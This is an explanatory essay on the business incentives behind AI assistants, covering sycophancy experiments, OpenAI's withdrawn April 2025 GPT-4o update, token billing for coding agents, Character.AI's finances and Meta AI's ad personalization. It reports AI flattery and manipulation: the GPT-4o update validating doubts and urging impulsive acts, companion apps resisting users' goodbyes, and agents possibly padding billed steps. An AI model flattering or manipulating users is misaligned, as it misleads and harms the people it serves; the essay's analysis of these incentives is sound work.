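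So for personal advice, many people seem to choose an assistant by how it makes them feel. But the neutral chatbot was unusual, because a second pass through the model removed validating language from its answers. Although all three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, this editing may have made the neutral one stiff. The choices also didn't include an ordinary commercial assistant, and three turns is a short trial.

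### Noticing flattery may not be enough

People might discount flattery if they could spot it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers some hope that they can, because its participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. But the questionnaire asked them about sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people called the approving assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

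People may also enjoy flattery that they recognize. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites studies in which people rated computers higher for flattering them, even when they knew the praise was insincere. Recognizing flattery doesn't necessarily reduce *F* in the inequality above. It helps only if it also makes people look harder at how useful the advice is.

A user can test an assistant by describing the same quarrel in two new conversations with memory turned off, writing once as each person involved and giving the same facts both times. If the assistant sides with the writer both times, it is telling at least one of them what they want to hear. The result from one quarrel could be misleading, so it would be better to try ten and count how often the verdict changes with the writer.

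### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The overly agreeable update that OpenAI had to withdraw was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The company's accounts of the episode describe in unusual detail how users' approval can mislead a provider.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers during training on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's use of memories about the user may also have made it more sycophantic.

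A small change in the weights can be enough. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9:

| Weight on users' approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the weight on approval rises from 30% to 40%, the flattering answer scores highest, and training then makes the model more likely to give similar answers.

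Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Automated tests also looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update.

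OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, user feedback and internal signals that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI says the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison's (2025) favourite example came from a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had called a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

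In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to hold a model back over its behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Anyone assessing another provider can ask whether it runs similar tests and has ever delayed a release because of them.

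### Did the market correct the error?

OpenAI seems to have withdrawn the update mainly because of complaints, publicity and its own judgement. It mentions no loss of customers in its accounts of the withdrawal, and most subscribers would not have reached their next payment before the update was gone. Fear of losing customers may still have made OpenAI act faster, and defenders of the switching argument can point out that a company with many competitors released a worse product and withdrew it within days.

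The A/B test is closer to the choice the switching argument relies on, because those users were reacting to their own conversations before any public outcry. They liked the update, and press reports suggest they were also more likely to come back the next day. If a rival had offered the same model, OpenAI would have expected, based on its own measures, that the rival would win users. So the episode is better evidence that approval signals favour flattery than that the market corrects it.

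It also shows that a company can overrule those signals, as OpenAI did once the flattery had become blatant and public. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that people like roughly the amount of validation they already get and object to getting much more. Milder flattery is a harder case, because an assistant that takes the user's side in a quarrel somewhat too often doesn't produce absurd replies for people to share as screenshots.

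The same pattern appears at another company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to hold false beliefs, or make judgments or act in ways that conflict with their own values. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe form of these problems occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was useful in some other way. But a provider that trained on these ratings without correcting for this pattern would risk encouraging more conversations with these signs.

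### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers offered people different choices:

| Experiment | Subject | Choice offered | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 mostly economic decisions | Typical flattery or more of it | Slightly against more |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A real personal conflict | Approval or disapproval | 13% more willing to return after approval |
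| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | Agreement, neutrality or challenge | 54.6% chose agreement |

The three results could all be true if people want an assistant that is somewhat on their side but dislike both condemnation and gushing. The switching argument depends most on whether people would leave today's typical assistant for one that is equally warm but a little franker, and none of the experiments shows whether they would.

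The topic of the advice probably matters too. Advice on how to split an investment can include a fact the user recognizes as new, so they notice some of its value before they learn the outcome. Advice on a quarrel also involves judging how the person asking behaved. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks involved decisions such as sharing money with strangers, not questions about whether participants had treated a friend badly. They caution that flattery may have stronger effects where someone's identity or self-image is at stake.

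That would leave the switching argument reasonably sound for most of what people ask, since life advice is a small part of ChatGPT's use, even by the higher count in OpenAI's internal documents. Sharma and colleagues found the signs they looked for mainly in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

The one long experiment offers little sign that longer use exposes bad advice. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving unwise behaviour such as neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable chatbot consistently found it more helpful than people with the neutral chatbot found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7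 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with others.

The difference is small, and mood did not differ between the groups. The researchers paid people to complete the sessions, and each person used only one chatbot. The ratings therefore show that people didn't tire of being agreed with in three weeks, but not that they would have kept choosing a chatbot that agreed with them. Dropout rates didn't differ between the chatbots, but the payments gave people a reason to stay.

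To choose the more useful assistant, users may need to learn how its advice turned out. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with shopping advice from two versions of a small model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. People were marginally more satisfied with the first version initially, but clearly more satisfied with the second once they learned how their purchase had turned out.

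A shopper who orders a camera without a feature they need will find out within days. Personal advice seldom gets such a clear test, but some people do learn from how it turns out. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me". If they had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, that would still have counted as approval. Users who regret the result may switch, but only if they blame the assistant rather than themselves or the person who received the message.

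### An experiment that would settle it

The best test would let people choose between two assistants in everyday life for long enough to see some results. Both would run on the same model and be equally warm, but one would agree with the user about as often as commercial assistants do, and the other would agree only when the facts supported it. The assistants would have neutral names. Participants would try both in the first week, then use either as they liked for three months, and they would not be paid per conversation.

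The researchers would also randomly vary how hard it is to switch assistants. Half the participants could switch with one tap, while the rest would have to spend ten minutes moving their notes. A few weeks after participants asked for advice, the researchers would message a separately chosen random half to remind them what the assistant had said and ask how things had turned out.

The researchers would need a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on whether the user felt flattered. For factual questions, they could check the answers. For quarrels, they could ask the other person, with everyone's permission, whether things had improved, and have raters judge the advice without knowing which assistant gave it. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50% of one group and 55% of the other mainly using the agreeable assistant. They should exclude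 people at risk of delusion or self-harm and stop the study early if the agreeable assistant was doing serious harm.

If people who could switch easily moved towards the franker assistant, and its advice proved better, free choice would be protecting them, as the argument predicts. If only those who got reminders moved, providers could make switching more protective by telling people how earlier advice had turned out. But if easy switching led people to use the agreeable assistant more, and its advice on quarrels proved worse, easier switching would be harming people who asked for such advice, even if it still helped those who wanted a spreadsheet formula.

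## Apply the tests to five kinds of product

Chatbots that look alike can have very different incentives. The table applies the tests to five products as of early December 2026: ChatGPT's free plan, which has ads; the ad-free ChatGPT Plus; GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can also work through programming tasks as an agent; Character.AI, a companion app; and Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. "No data" marks gaps in the public evidence.

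| Product | What users come for | Whether it prolongs use | What another message costs and earns | How easily users leave | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free plan | Mostly information, advice and writing | No data on unwanted extra time | Costs more than its ads earn, on average | Easily | Shopping questions, return visits, upgrades |
| ChatGPT Plus | Probably much the same; no separate data | No data on unwanted extra time | Costs a little; earns only if it helps renewal | Easily, until they connect other accounts | Renewal, through usefulness or habit |
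| GitHub Copilot | Writing and repairing code | No data on wasted steps | Uses up prepaid credits, then adds to the bill | No data; the code itself is easy to move | Finished work if buyers check, longer jobs if they don't |
| Character.AI | Company and role-play | Probably; many companion apps resist goodbyes | Costs more than it earns, on average | Hard for attached users; no data on departures | Time and attachment |
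| Meta AI | No data | Suggests questions beside posts; no data on the effect | Cost unknown; earns later, through the feed | Easy to ignore, but tied to the social network | Disclosure, and time in the feed |

### ChatGPT with and without ads

The published samples of ChatGPT messages combine the free and paid plans. Paying users may use ChatGPT more for work, but no published data separate the two groups. The randomized test of follow-up offers described earlier would fill the two gaps in the evidence on prolonging conversations.

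On the free plan, the average message costs more to answer than its ads bring in, so OpenAI has little to gain from idle chat and more to gain from questions about shopping. Where OpenAI asks permission before personalizing ads, it chooses them by the current topic, the user's general location and the type of device until the user agrees (Help Net Security, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026). Until then, it has less reason to draw out personal details unrelated to the question.

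A Plus subscriber sees no ads but doesn't necessarily get a model shaped by different incentives. The overly agreeable GPT-4o update reached both subscribers and free users, and ratings from either group could influence a model they share.

Someone who asks casual questions can easily leave either plan. Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's share of unique users across apps and the web fell below 50% in March 2026, so many people already use something else.

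### A coding agent that charges by the token

Billing by use reverses the cost argument. Since 1 June 2026, GitHub has charged for Copilot by the token instead of by "premium requests", counting input, output and cached text at each model's list price. According to The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026*, GitHub's product chief, Mario Rodriguez, justified the change by saying that the computing cost of agents' work varies widely.

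Suppose an agent repairs a bug in steps. At each step it reads 5,000 new tokens of code and test results, writes 500, and rereads everything from the earlier steps. At the token prices in the earlier chat example, with the caching discount but no storage fee, a 20-step job costs the customer $0.51 and a 40-step job costs $1.46. If computing costs the provider half what it charges, the longer job raises its profit from $0.25 to $0.73. On a flat-rate plan, the 20 extra steps would cost the provider about $0.47 and bring in no revenue.

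Copilot's plans combine the two systems. Copilot Pro costs $10 a month and includes $10 of credits, enough for 19 of the shorter jobs or six of the longer ones. Until the credits run out, extra steps bring GitHub no extra income. After that, the customer has to buy more credits or stop using the agent. Code completions, which finish a line as the programmer types, don't use credits, so the original cost argument still applies to them. When Copilot runs another company's model, much of the income from a longer job may go to that company rather than GitHub.

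We don't know whether buyers notice unnecessary steps. The closest research is about dishonest billing, a different problem. The same word can count as one token or several, depending on how the system splits it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider could overcharge by reporting a more expensive split without raising suspicion. It proposes charging by the character, so the split doesn't affect the price. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving an independent auditor access to information about how the model generated its answer, because users can't check the count themselves.

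Hidden reasoning makes checking even harder. *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that a dishonest provider could evade three recent auditing methods, partly because customers pay for reasoning they never see. These papers analyse what providers could do, not what any named provider has done. An honest count would not prevent padding either. If an agent reads the same file four times, the bill is accurate but includes three unnecessary readings, and charging by the character would not remove them.

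Extra steps aren't always waste, since a second round of tests may catch a fault that the first missed. A software team could compare agents on 50 bugs it has already fixed, giving each agent the original faulty code and checking the repairs with tests the agent can't see. Dividing each agent's total bill by its number of successful repairs gives the cost per repair. An agent that charges $0.90 a job and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.00 per repair, which is less than the $1.28 for an agent that charges $0.51 and succeeds 40% of the time. An engineer could then read the logs of the ten most expensive jobs and mark steps that contributed nothing.

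A large business can afford to run this kind of test, but a programmer working alone may notice only that the bug is fixed and their credits are running low.

### A companion app that held attention and lost money

Character.AI's users spend far more time with it than ChatGPT's users spend with ChatGPT, but the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn statement the next day. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it, nearly six times Apptopia's estimate for ChatGPT's daily users in May. The filing doesn't specify whether the 120-minute average dates from before or after the company stopped minors from using open-ended chat.

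Character.AI earned money from both subscriptions and ads. Its monthly subscription revenue grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. It introduced ads in mid-2025, and monthly ad revenue rose from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. If its ad networks pay by the view, as is common in apps, its ad income depends on how much time people spend in the app, as a feed's does.

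Each hour of conversation brought in very little revenue. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, citing Reuters, reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026. That is about $7.0 million a month, or 58 cents per monthly user. In August, revenue was 44 cents per user, including 21 cents from ads.

If each monthly user opened the app on ten days, users spent 240 million hours on it in total. Computing would then have cost about three cents an hour, a fifth of the 15 cents estimated earlier for an hour of steady chat with an assistant. Revenue would have been only about two cents an hour. The computing bill may also include work other than answering users, in which case an extra hour of chat cost less than three cents.

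*Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026) emphasizes that computing costs rise with every conversation. Those costs explain much of the company's loss of $8–9 million a month, but it would still have lost $1–2 million a month if computing had been free. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that large legal bills contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

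Character.AI tried to earn more from its users while spending less on them. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment*, the company introduced in-app purchases in early 2026 and used simpler models for some conversations, while users noticed more ads and more limits on use. Longer conversations could bring in more advertising revenue but also raised computing costs, so the company had reasons both to prolong and to limit them. An app can therefore hold attention for two hours a day without profiting from it, at least while its owners expect better returns later.

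The finding that companion apps often respond manipulatively when users say goodbye makes it more likely that some of those two hours are unwanted. We can't tell from it how much of that time is unwanted, because people who open an app for role-play may want a long session.

#### Age limits and leaving

In October 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, and later removed their access altogether. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called these steps more conservative than its peers'. Families had sued the company over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several of those cases, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

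An age limit works only if the company knows users' ages. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* reports that, according to American state attorneys general, Character.AI's database holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The count of minors' accounts doesn't include children who registered as adults, and it doesn't show how many of the accounts were still in use.

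Users who want to leave can export their data, but a transcript doesn't reproduce a character's manner in another app. The protests over GPT-4o show how much some people care about that manner. Leaving also doesn't erase what someone has confided. The attorneys general warned that a buyer might not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

On 2 December, Character.AI selected a new company, Smirks and Pangs, to buy the app and its models. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, and that a judge still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 December. Character.AI values the whole bid at over $32 million, including non-cash items, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is about six months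 of revenue at August's rate, a low price for an app that takes up so much of its users' time, though the legal risks probably reduced it.

### Meta AI earns its money in the feed

Meta can profit from a conversation with Meta AI after the conversation ends. Since 16 December 2025, in most regions, it has used people's exchanges with the assistant to personalize the posts, videos and ads in its apps. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Even if the assistant answers a hiking question in one message, the exchange could still make Instagram more absorbing afterwards.

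Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of the $64.2 billion that Meta's apps earned in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*. If information from chats with Meta AI raised ad income by 0.1%, Meta would earn about $63 million more a quarter. At GPT-6 Sol's list price, that would pay for 15 billion short exchanges, or about 15 for each of Meta AI's billion monthly users in 2025. Meta hasn't published the chats' actual effect on its ad income or the cost of an answer.

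An expert interviewed by Roytburg (2025) predicts that Meta will next design bots to keep people talking. Meta could learn more from longer chats, but the first mention of a new baby is probably more useful to advertisers than the fortieth message about it. Meta may therefore gain more when users often reveal new things about themselves than when they have long conversations, and a test that measures only chat length could miss this.

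Users can adjust what they see, but *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reports that they can't opt out of having their chats used for personalization. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show people ads, but that statement doesn't cover recommended posts. WhatsApp chats affect a person's other Meta accounts only if the person has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

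Age matters here too, though Meta's limit applies to advertising, not access to the assistant. A working group at Japan's communications ministry found that Meta uses conversations between Meta AI and users aged 18 and over for ads, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). The review covered Meta's practices in Japan, so the finding may not apply elsewhere.

People who never open Meta AI may also be affected. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Instagram's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell the assistant about a user. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Meta planned to start using people's activity on other companies' sites and apps in July 2026 to personalize both their feeds and their AI replies, first in the United States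 and several other countries. Turning off this personalization doesn't stop Meta from collecting the data.

It is hard to tell what people come to Meta AI for, because some of them encounter it while browsing. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did Meta Change Its AI After Tracking Children's Data?* (2026) describes a mother who posted a video of herself and her daughter singing in a car, and found that Meta AI suggested the question "Who is the child passenger?" Meta admitted that the feature had "missed the mark" and changed it to prevent similar prompts about personal information. A person who taps such a suggestion didn't arrive with a task, even if the message looks like a request for information.

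Someone who dislikes Meta AI can ask ChatGPT instead while still using Instagram's feed, which is where Meta makes its money.

### How verdicts go wrong

Judging the company instead of the product would give the wrong result for Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta earns nearly all its money from ads, but Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* reports that Muse has none. Muse has a free tier and charges $20 or $100 a month for heavier use. Mark Zuckerberg has also suggested charging merchants a small fee when Muse helps someone buy or sell something or save money. For now, unnecessary steps by Muse mostly cost Meta money, but a merchant fee would give Meta a reason to encourage purchases. Meta also runs Meta AI, which has quite different incentives.

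Testing on a paid plan can be just as misleading. A reviewer with a ChatGPT Plus account never sees the ads, but only about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. The share may be smaller for Character.AI. If its subscribers paid an average of $10 a month, August's subscription revenue came from about 280,000 people, or 2% of its monthly users. A fair test would use a new free account with the default settings, then repeat the questions on a paid one.

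The third mistake is to let one favourable result outweigh the rest. Character.AI lost money on an average hour of chat, which on its own would suggest that it had good reason to limit use, but it also ran ads, and its users grew attached and spent two hours a day on it. Meta AI could do well on a test of conversation length while Meta uses what people tell it in a product that profits from their time. Unfavourable results need the same care, since a coding agent that earns more from longer jobs may still be good value to a team that checks what each successful repair costs.

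## Judge whether the differences will last

The verdicts on the five products are as of December 2026, and a new price, owner or source of income could change any of them. Some of the four differences are inherent to assistants, but others may exist only because the market is young and investors are still covering the losses.

To tell which are which, imagine three changes: computing costs fall to a tenth of today's level, ads come to supply half of a provider's revenue, and two or three companies end up with nearly all the users. These are judgements about whether each difference would survive each change:

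| Difference | Computing at a tenth of the cost | Half of revenue from ads | Two or three leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People come with tasks | Survives | Survives, but shopping tasks become worth more | Survives |
| Long conversations cost money | Mostly disappears for text chat | Matters only if an answer costs more than it earns | Little effect |
| Subscriptions reward usefulness | Weaker, because habit becomes cheaper to encourage | Disappears for people who see ads | Depends on whether a leader stays free of ads |
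| Switching is easy | Survives, and small rivals become cheaper to run | Survives if a good ad-free rival remains | Weaker |

### How long a tenfold fall would take

Researchers agree that answers of a given quality are getting cheaper but disagree widely about how fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on a standard test. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost $0.12. Epoch's trend line for the price of matching GPT-4's score on those questions falls 40-fold a year. Across all 21 of Epoch's trend lines, the yearly fall ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of about 50-fold.

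Token prices alone don't show what an answer costs, because some models use far more tokens than others. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models, but only about half as fast across all models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) now also gives a rough estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and acknowledges that the institute's earlier figures fit reasoning models poorly.

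Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured list prices across the whole market, adjusted for how capable each model is. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly over the same period. The whole decline came from new models that could do more at a similar price, and the adjusted price stopped falling in 2026.

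| What the researchers measured | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token price of the cheapest model with a given score | 50-fold (median) | 7 months |
| Cost of reaching a given score on a test | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| List price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

Which rate applies to an assistant depends on what people use it for. Someone who chats about their day may not need a better model next year, so the provider can use the cheapest small model for that work. Someone with a hard legal question wants the best model available, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models through the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar split in token prices, which halved about every 13 months for the cheapest class of model but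 showed no clear trend for flagships.

Newer models, especially those that reason before answering, tend to write more tokens per answer. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but the model writes 4,000 tokens instead of 400, the answer costs as much as before. Better training can reverse the increase. In Epoch AI's example, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

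The price of a completed task would be the best guide, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, of Epoch, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to check it.

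So ordinary chat will probably become ten times cheaper within a few years, while the most demanding work may not. Most of the cost argument would then no longer apply to ordinary chat, the use that worries critics most. In the earlier subscription example, 100 extra messages cost 50 cents and paid for themselves if one more subscriber in 200 renewed. If computing cost a tenth as much, those messages would cost five cents, and a subscriber would be worth $190 instead of $100 because serving them would cost less. The messages would then pay for themselves if one more subscriber in 3,800 renewed. An average ChatGPT message earned about a tenth of a cent from ads in 2026, which would also more than cover an exchange with GPT-6 Sol at the lower computing cost.

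The shortage of computing capacity is another reason to discourage idle chat, but Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to be temporary. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply, even though the capacity available for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

### From "last resort" to launch

In 2024, Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and considered them a "last resort". Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) quotes him giving much the same reason as the critics, that ads put a company's incentives at odds with its users'. He expected richer people's subscriptions to pay for a free version for everyone else. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would carry ads.

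Altman didn't break a promise, because he had only called ads a last resort. But language models had not changed in a way that resolved his objection. OpenAI's need for money had grown, and Altman put its spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Fidji Simo, who was to run OpenAI's consumer products, presented the ads as a way to give more people access to AI. Both explanations could be true, since serving free users costs money that has to come from somewhere.

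The episode suggests that OpenAI relied on subscriptions early on more because of its circumstances than because of the nature of assistants. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI will treat people who still pay. ChatGPT Plus has no ads, and OpenAI has a reason to keep it that way as long as enough people will pay $20 a month to avoid them. Streaming companies also kept ad-free plans when they introduced cheaper ones with ads.

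### What would bind Anthropic to its pledge

Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads covers sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't request. The company argues that ads, once introduced, tend to spread as they become part of revenue targets. But it doesn't rule out a reversal, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach".

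The pledge also leaves room for other payments that could influence an assistant. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish and says that users, not advertisers, should initiate them. It does not say whether it might take a commission from the seller. Even if a user initiated the purchase by asking Claude to buy running shoes, a commission could give Anthropic a reason to favour one shop.

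Anthropic has staked some of its reputation on the pledge. According to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, its Super Bowl campaign used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." If Anthropic reversed course, rivals could easily use that line against it. Customers might forgive the change, though, especially if every other assistant already carried ads.

Income from businesses probably protects the pledge more. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from business customers and has 100 million free users. If each free user brings in $1 a year from ads, roughly the current figure for ChatGPT, ads would add $100 million. Losing 0.2% of the business revenue because customers trusted the company less would cancel that gain. If each free user brings in $40, the figure that OpenAI's projections imply for 2030, ads would add $4 billion, and it would take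 an 8% loss of business revenue to cancel the gain. The temptation to break the pledge can therefore grow as ads earn more per user, even if the company's principles stay the same.

A pledge binds a company to the extent that breaking it would cost more than the company would gain. A provider could promise in its contracts to refund a year's fees to every subscriber if it introduced ads. With 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, that would cost $2.4 billion. The provider could also let an outside body veto a change. A veto would protect free users better, because they have no fees to refund. Anyone assessing a pledge should check whether it covers free accounts and who could enforce it.

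### Feeds of generated video

Users' tasks shape an assistant only if companies keep building products for tasks. In September 2025, Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI released Sora, an app for making such videos and scrolling through other people's. Companies can therefore build feeds with generative AI. But the launches are weak evidence that assistants themselves are turning into feeds, because people can use ChatGPT without ever opening Sora. The launches also don't prove that these feeds are profitable, since a company can close one that costs too much to run.

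A video feed avoids part of the cost problem because many people can watch the same clip. If a clip costs a dollar to generate, the cost per view is ten cents with ten viewers and one ten-thousandth of a cent with a million. An answer about one person's lease or quarrel is rarely useful to anyone else, so the provider has to generate a new one for each user. This part of the cost difference comes from the nature of conversation, not from an immature market. It would remain if computing costs fell tenfold, but the sums might then be too small to affect what a company does.

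### Agents that work while the user is away

Nobody is watching while an agent compares insurance quotes overnight, so the agent is a poor fit for a company that depends on ads. If planning a holiday in chat takes 30 messages and 26% of the answers carry an ad, the share Similarweb estimated for ChatGPT, the user sees about eight ads. If an agent plans the holiday and returns one report, the user sees at most one. A provider that moves people from chat to agents therefore has to earn more from fees or commissions.

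This is the best argument that the difference in tasks will last, but it depends on whether people can let agents work unsupervised. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. While that remains true, someone has to check the results, and the provider can bring that person back with progress reports and requests for approval. Some of those interruptions will be necessary, and a good test is whether they become less frequent as the agent gets better at the job.

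Cost may not be the main obstacle to agents doing longer jobs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that among the tasks models complete, longer ones don't cost more relative to human labour. But it cautions that models fail most long tasks, and that the ones they complete are probably the cheaper ones. If an agent succeeded at a ten-hour job only one time in five, a person would still have to check its work to know which attempt had succeeded.

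### What happened to Google and Facebook

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, published a paper about their new search engine, Google. In an appendix, they warned that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from users' needs. Google began selling ads beside its search results in 2000.

So Google's founders understood the danger and accepted advertising money anyway, much as Altman did. But search didn't become a feed, and people still come to Google with a question. The founders predicted bias, and an assistant that recommends a purchase too readily would repeat Google's problem more than Facebook's.

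People who come with a task can tell when a product has failed them, but that protects them only if they have a better alternative and are willing to switch. In a market with few leaders, they may not. In August 2024, U.S. judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His ruling cites a 2020 Google study that found the company would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse.

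Facebook sold ads almost from its start in 2004 and introduced its News Feed in 2006, but by Brady and Finkel's account it didn't rank posts by engagement until 2009. An assistant that looks harmless in its first year of advertising could likewise change several years later, when the company has more data and more pressure to grow.

We can't easily tell how much of Facebook's change was due to advertising. As people added friends, they had more posts than they could read, so even a subscription service might have started choosing which ones to show. A company that chose posts based on what users valued on reflection might have built a very different feed, but we have no such version of Facebook to compare.

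Google and Facebook also prove little because critics didn't choose them at random. If half of all ad-funded products turned against their users, two chosen at random would both have done so only a quarter of the time, but critics looking for examples could always find two that had. Wikipedia, which has run on donations since the early 2000s, seldom appears in these comparisons. Google and Facebook are also imperfect guides because assistants cost more to run and Anthropic earns income from businesses.

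### What the two sides disagree about

The columnist Parmy Olson, writing in The Japan Times before ChatGPT had ads, argues that relying on subscriptions belongs to an early stage of the market. She considers subscriptions healthy for users because they encourage companies to make their products as useful as possible. But she expects subscription revenue to reach a limit and companies to turn to ads, starting a new phase of the attention economy. Brady and Finkel reach a similar conclusion from their research on social media.

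Olson was right about ChatGPT's ads, but her reason is less certain. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 100 million paying users, and OpenAI introduced ads while that number was still rising. Whether ads will also revive the attention economy depends partly on whether OpenAI keeps charging advertisers mainly by the click.

The opposing view is that some of the differences will last because people pay for assistants to do useful work. Narayanan and Kapur support part of this view. They agree that the market is immature, but they expect most of its revenue to come from businesses once it matures. They also dispute that willingness to pay has a fixed limit, because they expect AI to become essential to most office work. Falling token prices needn't reduce the industry's income if people respond by using many more tokens. A company that depends on business customers has to deliver finished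 work, and it would lose sales by wasting their employees' time.

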